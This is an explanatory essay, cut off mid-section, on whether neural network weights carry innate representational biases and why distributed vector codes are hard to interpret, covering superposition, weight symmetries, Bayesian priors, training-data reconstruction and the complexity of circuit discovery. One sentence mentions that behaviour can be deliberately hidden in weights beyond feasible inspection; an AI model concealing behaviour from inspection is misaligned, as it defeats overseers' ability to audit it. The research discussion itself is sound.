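# Can a neural network's weights hide an innate preference, and why are its vector codes hard to read?

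## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples; no programmer chooses them. A trained network may complete sentences or sort photographs very well, but we can't tell by looking at its weights what form it uses to encode what it has learned. It might encode a sentence as a tree of nested phrases, as a flat chain of words, or in some form that no linguist has described. We also can't tell by looking at the weights whether the network favoured one of these forms before training.

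Linguists ran into this difficulty when they began to treat networks as models of how people learn grammar. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, traced two traditions back to 1957: Noam Chomsky's generative linguistics, which describes a language by a formal grammar, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks. Many generative linguists hold that children are born with a rich Universal Grammar, a set of principles that limits which grammars they consider. Pater thought the argument for Universal Grammar was incomplete without a specific theory of learning, and he proposed to take that theory from neural networks. Joining the two fields might show how much of a grammar a learner can get from experience, and what "must be hard-wired". A plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward, suits the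 test because it starts with no syntactic categories or trees.

In one reply, *Generative Grammar, Neural Networks, and the Implementational Mapping Problem* (2019), the linguist Ewan Dunbar pointed out that when learning is over we cannot tell whether the network has learned a tree, since "all we see is a sequence of numbers". The implementational mapping problem, as he called it, is the task of matching an abstract system of representation to an opaque vector of parameters (another word for weights) that may or may not be an instance of it. Pater had mentioned that one can inspect a network's insides, and cited early studies by Jeffrey Elman that found signs of syntactic categories there. But researchers had no agreed standard for deciding whether a network contained a given representation.

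Dunbar's preprint of the reply, *Generative grammar, neural networks, and the implementational mapping problem*, sets the problem within a scheme from David Marr's work on vision. Marr held that a full understanding of an information-processing system needs three levels of analysis:

- The computational level states which inputs must lead to which outputs.
- The algorithmic level spells out how the system encodes information and what steps it takes.
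- The implementational level explains in what sense the physical system carries out those steps.

Generative grammar works at the computational and algorithmic levels and leaves open how the machinery implements them. With neural networks, we have all of the machinery but don't know the algorithm it carries out.

The same preprint lists questions about how a trained network might relate to a linguistic theory T, which permits some grammars and excludes others. The network may have learned a grammar that T permits, in a different notation, or only an approximation to one. It may instead have reached a solution that T permits but nobody foresaw, or one outside T. Dunbar also asks whether every setting of weights that the architecture could learn amounts to a grammar of T, whether the architecture could represent every grammar of T, and whether it would need evidence that no child gets. Knowing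 that the learner is a neural network rules out none of these answers, because such networks can in principle approximate any function.

Pearl (2019), in *Some thoughts on Pearl 2019 + Dunbar 2019*, also reported Dunbar's point that one must know which representations are meant to be there before one can find the correspondence. She added that neurolinguists face the same problem with recordings from human brains. Seven years later, researchers still frame the argument in terms of Marr's levels. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) responds to critics, several of whom accept that language models match people in much of their behaviour but deny that this justifies conclusions about the algorithm.

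### Weights, activations, architecture, training

Pater's article describes a network small enough to work through by hand. One input unit is 1 if an object is black and 0 if not, and the other is 1 if it is a star and 0 if not. Both connect to one output unit, "black" with a weight of 0.75 and "star" with a weight of 0.34. The output unit adds up what it receives and switches on if the sum exceeds 0.5. A black star gives 1.09, a black diamond 0.75, and a white star 0.34, so the network picks out the black objects.

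The weights here are 0.75 and 0.34, and they stay the same whatever object comes in. The activations are the units' values for a particular object, so they change with every input. The architecture is the fixed layout of the units, their layers and their connections.

A network's architecture limits what its weights can do. No pair of weights lets this network pick out objects that are black or stars but not both. It needs a hidden layer, which is a set of units between input and output, and Pater gives a version with two hidden units. The first has weights of 0.26 for black and 0.27 for star, and the second has 0.81 and 0.60. The output unit applies weights of −0.3 to the first hidden unit and 0.6 to the second.

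| Object | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Sum at output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black star | 0.53, on | 1.41, on | 0.3 | off |
| White star | 0.27, off | 0.60, on | 0.6 | on |
| Black diamond | 0.26, off | 0.81, on | 0.6 | on |
| White diamond | 0, off | 0, off | 0 | off |

Hidden unit 1 detects "both", hidden unit 2 detects "at least one", and the output subtracts one from the other. This describes the network at Marr's algorithmic level, which we can do only because the example has six weights and four possible inputs. Even here, the behaviour does not determine the algorithm, because the same architecture can give the same answers using different intermediate properties. If the weights into hidden unit 1 are instead 1 and −1, those into hidden unit 2 are −1 and 1, and those into the output are 1 and 1, then hidden unit 1 detects "black but not a star", hidden unit 2 detects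 "a star but not black", and the output switches on for either.

Training finds such weights automatically. Linzen's *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, another reply to Pater, describes how this works for a language model, a network that predicts the next word. Given "the cat", the network uses its current weights to assign a probability to every word that might follow. If the next word turns out to be "is", the learning rule adjusts the weights so that "is" will get a higher probability in similar contexts. Most learning rules are variants of gradient descent, which estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The weights that training starts from are called the initial weights, and they are usually random numbers of a carefully chosen size.

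### Where a bias can sit before learning

Data usually fit more than one solution. Linzen's example is the English yes/no question. A learner sees "My walrus can giggle" turn into "Can my walrus giggle?" The learner could infer a rule that moves the leftmost auxiliary verb to the front, which requires only the order of the words, or one that moves the main clause's auxiliary, which requires something like a tree. The two rules produce different questions from "My walrus that will eat can giggle", a type of sentence that a child may never hear turned into a question.

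*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines inductive bias as the factors other than the data that influence which solutions a network discovers. A preference for a representation is an inductive bias that favours solutions that encode information in one form over solutions that use another form but fit the data equally well. Before learning begins, a bias can be present in the architecture, the initial weights or the learning rule.

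A network's architecture is a familiar source of innate bias. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so it treats a shape the same way wherever it appears. It also learns to classify images from less data than a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. An architecture's bias is not always this obvious. Linzen writes that the biases of most architectures "are not well characterized", and reports that recurrent networks differing only in the details of one equation generalised in surprisingly different ways.

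The initial weights can matter as much. Bencomo and colleagues cite earlier work that used meta-learning, which here means training across many related tasks to find good starting weights for new ones. The resulting network learned a new linguistic rule from 100 examples, while a network with the same architecture but ordinary initial weights needed about 20,000.

The learning rule gets less attention, but it can affect the form of a network's representations as well as the speed of learning. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in succession, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They repeated this with three learning rules, starting from the same initial weights. The rule called Shampoo, which takes into account how a change in one weight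 alters the best change for another, produced activations that spread over fewer dimensions than those from the two more common rules. The network had only 100 hidden units, and the researchers compare their examples to thought experiments. They also tuned each rule's settings separately, so the comparison is between whole training recipes.

Bencomo and colleagues mention two further sources of bias, the format of the data and the measure of error. The measure of error belongs with the learning rule, since it defines what the rule tries to reduce. The format of the data is separate from the network and can change while the architecture stays the same. For example, Bencomo and colleagues gave three of their four architectures the same objects both as images and as strings of bits.

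### Innate relative to what

Birth at least separates what is innate in a newborn from what it learns, but networks have no equivalent dividing point. Developers commonly train a model in stages, first pretraining it on a large, general body of data and then fine-tuning it on a narrower task. The weights at the end of pretraining are entirely learned, but they are also the initial weights for fine-tuning, where they act as a bias. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) accordingly treats the state of the parameters as a place to put a bias, alongside the architecture.

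Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) built experiments on this idea in *Injecting structural hints*. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized model on an artificial language with a single structural principle, then trained it on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque. The model therefore had a structural leaning, chosen by the experimenters, before it saw any human language. They treat this pretraining as the learner's inductive bias. Warstadt and colleagues (2020) similarly gave pretrained networks "the role of the learner" in *Learning Which Features Matter* to measure the networks' preferences.

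How learned weights turn into a bias is a question with an exact answer in at least one simple case. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study diagonal linear networks. Such a network multiplies each input dimension *d* by a coefficient and adds up the results, and each coefficient is built from products of a hidden weight and an output weight. After pretraining, the hidden weights carry over, and the experimenters reset the output weights so that the network as a whole gives zero for every input. Fine-tuning then supplies too few examples to determine the coefficients. Of all the settings that fit those examples perfectly, gradient descent reaches the one with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty on dimension *d* depends on

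k_d = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_d/c)²)) + γ²]²

where β_d is the coefficient that the dimension had at the end of pretraining, c is the overall scale of the original initial weights, λ (from −1 to 1) compares that scale between the hidden and the output layer, and γ is the value of the reset output weights. The larger k_d is, the less it costs to use the dimension. A dimension that mattered in pretraining has a large β_d and hence a large k_d, so the network will tend to reuse it. If λ is −1, the term with β_d vanishes, and pretraining leaves no preference behind. Whether experience hardens into a bias therefore depends on weights that were there before the experience.

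At the start of fine-tuning, two networks with different pretraining both output zero on every input, yet they will learn different things from the same data. No test of their outputs at that point could reveal this difference; one would have to train them further or look at the hidden weights. The theorem holds only for this very simple type of network, trained until it makes no errors, but Anguita and colleagues found that the same initial scales also affect generalisation in image classifiers and small transformers (the architecture behind current language models).

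Treating pretrained weights as a bias is a problem because pretraining also teaches facts. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) distinguish pretraining, which gives the network a head start on a task, from prior-training, which teaches it how to learn tasks of that kind. The results of both are stored in the same weights. They note that if ChatGPT did well on their test of language learning, nobody could tell whether it had a helpful bias or already knew the language. The word "innate" is therefore useful only in relation to a specific training run. It means present in the learner before that run, in the architecture, the initial weights or the learning rule.

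### How one vector holds several features

So far each unit in the examples has stood for one property. In most networks that is not so. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes and may use, such as "this word is plural", and a distributed code spreads each feature over many units while each unit takes part in many features. (The definition of a feature is looser than one would like. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three candidates and are not fully content with any of them.)

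Two features and two units are enough to see the effect. Let *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, and let the network store them as the vector

h = a(1, 1)/√2 + b(1, −1)/√2

Unit 1 then has the value (a + b)/√2 and unit 2 the value (a − b)/√2.

| a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both units respond to both features. Unit 1 alone cannot be used to tell *a* from *b*, and unit 2 is zero both when the two features are present and when they are absent. The code still loses no information, because the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are perpendicular. Adding the two units and dividing by √2 gives back *a* exactly, and subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 and dividing by √2 gives back *b*. The code turns the two feature axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi,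 Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45-degree rotation without the flip to illustrate that units can look muddled just because of the choice of coordinate system.

Whether single units deserve attention depends on what the network does with them next. If the next step only multiplies and adds, one could rotate the code by any angle and undo the rotation in the next weights without changing the network's behavior, so no axis is special. Many layers, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This makes the axes special, and training may align features with them, though Elhage and colleagues stress that it often does not.

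A rotation cannot help once there are more features than dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The overlap (inner product) between any two directions is −0.5. The reading for a feature is the inner product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, and the result is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right pair at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the stored vector is (0, 0), the same as for no features, so no method of reading can tell those two cases apart.

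In this arrangement, called superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, because overlapping features then rarely collide. Elhage and colleagues showed small networks learning it. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on inputs where features were often present kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the triangle above is the best layout. The inputs were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

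Real activations are harder to read than the ones in the examples, where the directions were given. In a trained network, we aren't told the directions, how many features there are, or what those features are.

### What the network uses, and what the learner preferred

Discussions of what networks represent often confuse the question of which representation a trained network uses with the question of whether the learner had a preference for that representation before training. Answering one does not answer the other. A learner with no preference for trees may end up using them because nothing else fits the data, and a learner with a strong preference for trees may lose it after enough examples that favour word order.

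The question about use concerns one finished set of weights, and answers to it vary in strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature. The first and weakest is that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. The second is that a decoder of a stated type can read the feature accurately, and the third is that the researcher has recovered its actual direction. The fourth, which is stronger in a different way, is that replacing the activations with a reconstruction from features leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The fifth is that altering the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway, and the sixth is that the whole account predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. The claims are not in a strict order of strength. A researcher can read a feature's value accurately and still have the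 wrong set of directions.

The question about disposition is which solution a learner would reach when the data allow more than one. We cannot answer it from a trained network alone, because the weights mix the effects of the data with those of the learner's initial preferences. We have to retrain the same learner from its starting point on different data, or train other learners on the same data.

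On the question of use, Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models do represent hierarchical structure, citing interventions inside the networks as well as behaviour, though they grant that the models' implicit parses can be wrong. On disposition, they deny that the success of language models counts against innate biases. They think it suggests that the biases needed for language can be soft, making some solutions likelier without forbidding others, and can come from sources not specific to language. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, who had also replied to Pater, doubt that the contrast between soft and hard constraints means much.

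The one firm connection between the questions is that a network must have acquired a linguistic feature before it can have a bias towards using it, as Warstadt and colleagues observe. But a network can acquire a feature without having that bias. For example, a pretrained network may encode whether a word is plural and still learn a rule about which word comes first, if the fine-tuning data allow that rule.

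## What the mathematics leaves undetermined

### What universal approximation implies

Dunbar's remark that neural networks can approximate any function refers to the universal approximation theorems. In the best-known version, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer and no loops approximates the function within that margin. One can write sentences of up to a given length as lists of numbers, so for any grammar, some network accepts and rejects those sentences just as the grammar would.

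This does little more than defeat one quick argument, that networks can't learn a grammar with trees because they have no trees built in. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them, and they may require a network too large to be practical. A network that agrees with a grammar on every sentence of up to 20 words may disagree with it on sentences of 21 words. The theorem also concerns only outputs, so a network could match a tree-based grammar using something like a long list of memorised cases.

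Matching a function exactly is harder than approximating it. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that most architectures can compute functions that a shallower network, however wide, can match exactly only if its weights take exceptional values.

An architecture that can express almost any function may still have a strong preference for some functions over others. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) defined the prior probability of a function as the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. They then estimated the same probability among only those draws that fit a training set perfectly. It varied between functions by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most likely functions were simple ones that made few errors on new data.

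### Different weights for the same function

The rule "black or star but not both" is an instance of exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here is a network for it with two ReLU units, which we can call network A:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. The second responds only when both are on, and the output subtracts that response from the count twice, reducing the count from 2 to 0.

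Swapping the two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. We can also multiply the second unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant −1) by 10. This makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from −2 to −0.2, cancels the change exactly.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, a 2021 paper, describes two symmetries of ReLU networks of any size, which are ways to change the weights without changing the network's output. The first is to reorder the units within a hidden layer. The second is to multiply a hidden unit's outgoing weights by any positive number and divide its incoming weights and bias by the same number. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, and each unit has a continuous range of scales.

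Transformers have further symmetries. Their attention heads, the components that move information between words, can change places like hidden units. Each head also compares words by multiplying a matrix of "query" weights with a matrix of "key" weights, and as Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, explain, one can replace the two matrices W_Q and W_K by

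W_Q M and W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

for any invertible matrix M, because M cancels out of the product. (Some ways of encoding word position restrict the choice of M.) As with the simple codes described earlier, one can also rotate the main vector that runs through all the layers, once one has folded the adjustable scales of the normalisation steps into neighbouring weights. Every layer's weights must then undo the rotation on reading and repeat it on writing.

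Li and Shen used these symmetries to test how different separately trained networks are. Averaging the weights of two such networks usually produces one that performs badly, so Li and Shen first searched among each network's equivalent versions for a pair that would mix well. For language models with 160 million parameters, networks anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights performed almost as well as the originals, though small losses remained for models with billions. Much of the apparent distance between two trained networks can therefore come from the choice of coordinates. However, the search chose versions that minimised the error along the line, so its success doesn't establish that the two networks used the same algorithm.

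Symmetries of order and scale matter little to what a network represents. In every reordered or rescaled version of network A, one unit still counts the inputs and another still detects "both". Dunbar would class these versions as notational variants. It would matter more if two sets of weights could produce the same function without being related by these symmetries.

Sometimes a network's function determines all its weights, up to the order and scale of the hidden units. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the function where it switches on, and the creases of network A lie along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. If we know the output at every point of the plane, we can recover the weights, up to order and scale, from the positions and sharpness of the creases and the flat region where both units are off. Grillo and Montúfar proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers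 each have at least two units has a region of weights that the function determines up to order and scale. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, and the region need not contain the weights that training finds.

In some networks, the function does not determine the weights, even up to the order and scale of the units. If all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything, as *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) points out. Deleting superfluous units does not always remove this freedom. Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks with no superfluous units in which a continuous family of different weights, unrelated by order or scale, computes the same function.

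### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

These theorems assume that we know the output for every real-valued input. Most evidence about a network covers far fewer cases, and then quite different algorithms can agree. Network B computes exclusive-or in the same way as the second version of the black-and-star network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

Where A counts the inputs, B compares them, and its output is the size of the difference.

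| Input | A's hidden units | B's hidden units | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

No reordering or rescaling of the hidden units turns A into B. A's hidden units distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1) but not (1, 0) from (0, 1). B's hidden units distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1) but output zero for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Because each code discards a distinction that the other keeps, no function, linear or otherwise, can translate one into the other. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that exclusive-or can generally be computed with several different sets of intermediate boundaries, each of which discards different information.

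The two networks give different outputs for the input (0.5, 0.5), but no object will ever produce that input if the inputs record whether an object is black and whether it is a star. The architecture has nine adjustable numbers if we include a bias for each unit, and the four possible inputs place only four conditions on them. A continuum of solutions meets those conditions. For example, the second unit of A could switch on at 1.5 instead of 1 if its outgoing weight were −4.

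Here we can tell A from B by looking at the hidden units, but access to the activations isn't always enough to single out one explanation. Researchers who enumerated explanations of small trained networks found many that fit equally well, and a theorem on alignment maps shows that almost any algorithm can be made to fit if the map is unrestricted.

### Prior and data in the final weights

Even if we knew exactly which rule a network had learned, we might not know why it had learned that one. Consider an idealised learner that is weighing a hierarchical rule against a rule based on word order. By Bayes' rule,

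final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the hierarchical rule divided by their probability under the other rule.

| Learner | Prior odds for the hierarchical rule | Likelihood ratio | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9:1 | 1:1 | 9:1 |
| Second | 1:9 | 81:1 | 9:1 |

The first learner began with odds of 9:1 in favor of the hierarchical rule and saw neutral data, so its odds stayed at 9:1. The second began with odds of 1:9 and saw strong evidence for the rule, such as four independent sentences that were each three times as probable under it as under the alternative. That evidence multiplied its odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which also brought them to 9:1. From any prior odds, some body of data would lead to 9:1, so we cannot infer the prior from the final odds alone.

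Someone who knows how strongly the data favoured one rule over the other can divide the final odds by that strength to recover the prior odds. For example, 9:1 divided by 81:1 is 1:9. If the prior is known instead, dividing the final odds by it gives the strength of the evidence, but not the sentences it came from.

Gradient descent adjusts a single setting of a neural network's weights, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps all its hypotheses and updates their odds. The nearest equivalent to those odds is how often training ends with each rule when it is repeated from different random initial weights. One trained network comes from only one of those runs, so it provides less information than the 9:1 odds in the table.

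Mingard and colleagues tested how close the equivalence is. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, counted how often training produced each function, and compared these counts with the functions' Bayesian probabilities. The two agreed well for several architectures and several variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Smaller differences depended on the variant and on settings such as batch size. The researchers concluded that bias comes mainly from how an architecture maps random weights to functions, and secondarily from the learning rule. They computed the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

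Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a much larger role for the learning rule when data are scarce. They studied small image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1, and estimated how accurate a network would typically be on new images if one picked it at random from all those that fit the training images. They compared this with networks trained by gradient descent. For their basic architecture, on a standard set of handwritten digits, the accuracies were as follows:

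| Training images | Random fitting weights | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank as the data grew, but for a deeper network on the same digits it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. With 30 images, the learning rule accounts for about half of the trained network's accuracy. We could not have predicted the trained network's behaviour from the architecture and the data alone.

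If training continues indefinitely with steps of constant size, the weights wander around a good solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) derives settings under which this wandering approximates the Bayesian distribution over weights. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the match is likely to fail. In a case that can be solved exactly, stochastic gradient descent ends up confined to a one-dimensional set of weights, while the Bayesian distribution gives every region some probability.

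These departures make it harder to work backwards from a trained network, because the final weights also depend on how the training was run. On the other hand, the weights hold far more information than a pair of odds, and some of it is about the data. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered a large part of the training images of some small classifiers from the final weights alone. Their method relies on the fact that long training drives certain networks towards weights θ that satisfy

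θ = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇_θ [yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output, and ∇_θ gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the quantity in brackets fastest. The numbers λᵢ are never negative and are zero except for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The weights are thus a weighted sum of contributions from individual examples. Haim and colleagues adjusted a set of invented examples until the sum matched the known weights.

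Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that this equation has infinitely many solutions if one has no prior knowledge of the data. One can replace an example x with two others on opposite sides of it. As long as all three switch on the same hidden units and have the same label, an example's contribution changes linearly with its position, so the sum stays the same. In one dimension, for instance, examples at 2 and 4 with λ = ½ each can replace an example at 3 with λ = 1. If the true examples leave some direction of the input space unused, the replacements can lie arbitrarily far from the original. Haim and colleagues had used knowledge about images to help them reconstruct training data. When Refael and colleagues weakened such knowledge, the reconstructions were further from the real data.

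### What the initial weights restore

When the initial weights are also available, one can see how far and in which direction training moved each weight. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this to search a large public collection of text for documents that would push a model from its original weights towards its fine-tuned ones. A news classifier trained on the selected documents reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark. The method found data with a similar effect even when the collection contained none of the true training data.

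In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the proportions of a training mixture. They fine-tuned the language models BERT and GPT-2 on texts from several categories in known proportions. They then constructed 15 intermediate networks on the straight line from the initial to the final weights, and measured how strongly sample texts from each category would push each network towards the final weights. A small second network, trained on mixtures of known composition, converted these measurements into estimated proportions. The best average error per category was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. The researchers knew the categories in advance and had labelled samples from each.

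Such estimates describe the data, which is one of the two unknowns. The initial weights also help with the other, the learner's preferences, because researchers can retrain the network from them on ambiguous data to measure those preferences. The initial weights of a fine-tuned model are often public, since many developers also release the pretrained version.

### Computation in an unreadable form

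Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how far a computation can be from any readable representation. Ordinary encryption turns a message into a ciphertext that looks like noise to anyone without the key. In a homomorphic scheme, one can also calculate with the ciphertexts. If E encrypts and D decrypts, there are operations ⊕ and ⊗ on ciphertexts such that

D(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b and D(E(a) ⊗ E(b)) = a × b

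A machine can chain these operations to carry out a long calculation without ever holding a readable number. Each step produces a new ciphertext that decrypts to the result the ordinary calculation would give at that step.

A system can systematically use a feature that no simple decoder could find in its activations. Structure can be hidden in the same way. Suppose a machine encrypts a sentence's syntax tree and then computes on the ciphertext. Anyone with the key can recover every phrase, so in one sense the tree is there, but to anyone else the code looks no more tree-like than one that gives every sentence an arbitrary label. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues doubt that analysing representations can always establish whether a computation is built up from parts.

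Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) have already run a language model this way. Their system, Themis, left the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unencrypted and encrypted everything that depended on the user's text. The encryption scheme can only add, multiply and shift numbers, so they approximated the model's other operations using these three. Processing 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 366.4 seconds on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Without encryption, the same chip needs a small fraction of a second.

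Homomorphic encryption is getting faster. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) report 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Even so, encryption enormously increases the computation required. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency is one of the practical constraints that push both brains and trained networks towards simpler codes. A network in training has a fixed number of units and layers, and using them for encryption would not reduce its errors. Homomorphic encryption is thus a worst case that shows what is possible in principle, but we can't use it to predict what gradient descent will produce, even as engineered systems get faster.

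The example also applies more to activations than to weights. Fan and colleagues' system hides the user's text and everything computed from it, but anyone may inspect the weights and see which operations the server performs. However, cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, someone can deliberately hide some kinds of behaviour in weights so that no feasible inspection will find them.

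### How hard it is to find a circuit

Suppose nobody has hidden anything and we have all the weights. We might start by asking which units are responsible for a given behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's units together with the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are removed.

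A circuit that gives the right output on the inputs we test may be wrong on others. In network A, the first hidden unit alone is enough for the input (1, 0), because the second contributes nothing there. But across the four binary inputs, the first unit alone gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it fails on (1, 1).

With two hidden units there are four subsets to try, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size, even for one input, is NP-complete, so a method that avoids this search in general is unlikely to exist. One can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. If the circuit must work for all possible inputs, the problem is in a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means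 ruling out a failure on every input.

The problem stays hard even for networks with few layers and for small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues found that none of the five standard kinds of approximation they considered makes it tractable. They obtained similar results for finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output, and for finding units that every sufficient circuit must include.

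Some more modest questions can be answered quickly. One can find all the units that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another. One can also find a circuit that is sufficient for a given input, along with one unit essential to that circuit. The method is to start with the whole network and remove units one at a time until the output changes. The last unit removed is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal, though that circuit may still contain any number of superfluous units.

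Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why some circuits found in practice contain unnecessary parts or stop matching the network on new inputs. A well-known automated method also removes components one by one and keeps each removal that hardly affects behaviour. Because it runs quickly, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to the easier one.

The proofs concern the worst case and apply directly to plain layered networks, which also form part of every standard transformer. A particular trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues read the experiments so far as evidence against this. Questions about a limited set of inputs offer more hope. Researchers can translate many of them into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. That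 problem is also NP-complete, but existing programs often solve large instances.

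## Networks given a known bias through their initial weights

A network's final weights mix what it learned with the biases it started with. Researchers can partly separate the two by building a network with a bias they have chosen. They put the bias into the initial weights, leave the architecture and learning rule unchanged, and compare the result with an otherwise identical network that starts from random weights. If the two networks learn differently from the same data, the difference must come from the initial weights.

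### Finding initial weights by meta-learning

A common method for this is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It has two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training: for each task, a copy of the network starts from the initial weights θ and takes one or more steps of gradient descent on training examples,

θ′ = θ − α ∇_θ E_train(θ)

where E is the error and α the step size. The outer loop measures the copy's error on new examples of the same task, and then changes the original initial weights:

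θ ← θ − β ∇_θ E_test(θ′)

The second gradient is with respect to the initial weights θ, not the copy's trained weights θ′, so the outer step moves θ in the direction that would have left the copy with less error after training.

Suppose a network has a single weight θ, and its error on a task is ½(θ − c)², where c is the right answer for that task. With α = 0.5, an inner step moves the weight halfway to c. If tasks with c = 2 and c = 4 are equally common, MAML converges to θ = 3, and one step then gives 2.5 or 3.5. A network that starts at 10 gets only as far as 6 or 7. But for a task with c = 20, a step from 3 gives 11.5 and a step from 10 gives 15, so the meta-learned start does worse. Each further step halves the remaining distance, so after ten steps the starting point hardly matters. Larger networks can show both effects, but their data often allow several solutions, and then the starting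 point can matter however long training lasts.

### Inductive bias distillation

McCoy and Griffiths used MAML to transfer a symbolic model's bias to a neural network, a procedure they call inductive bias distillation. They describe it in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature Communications* published in 2025.

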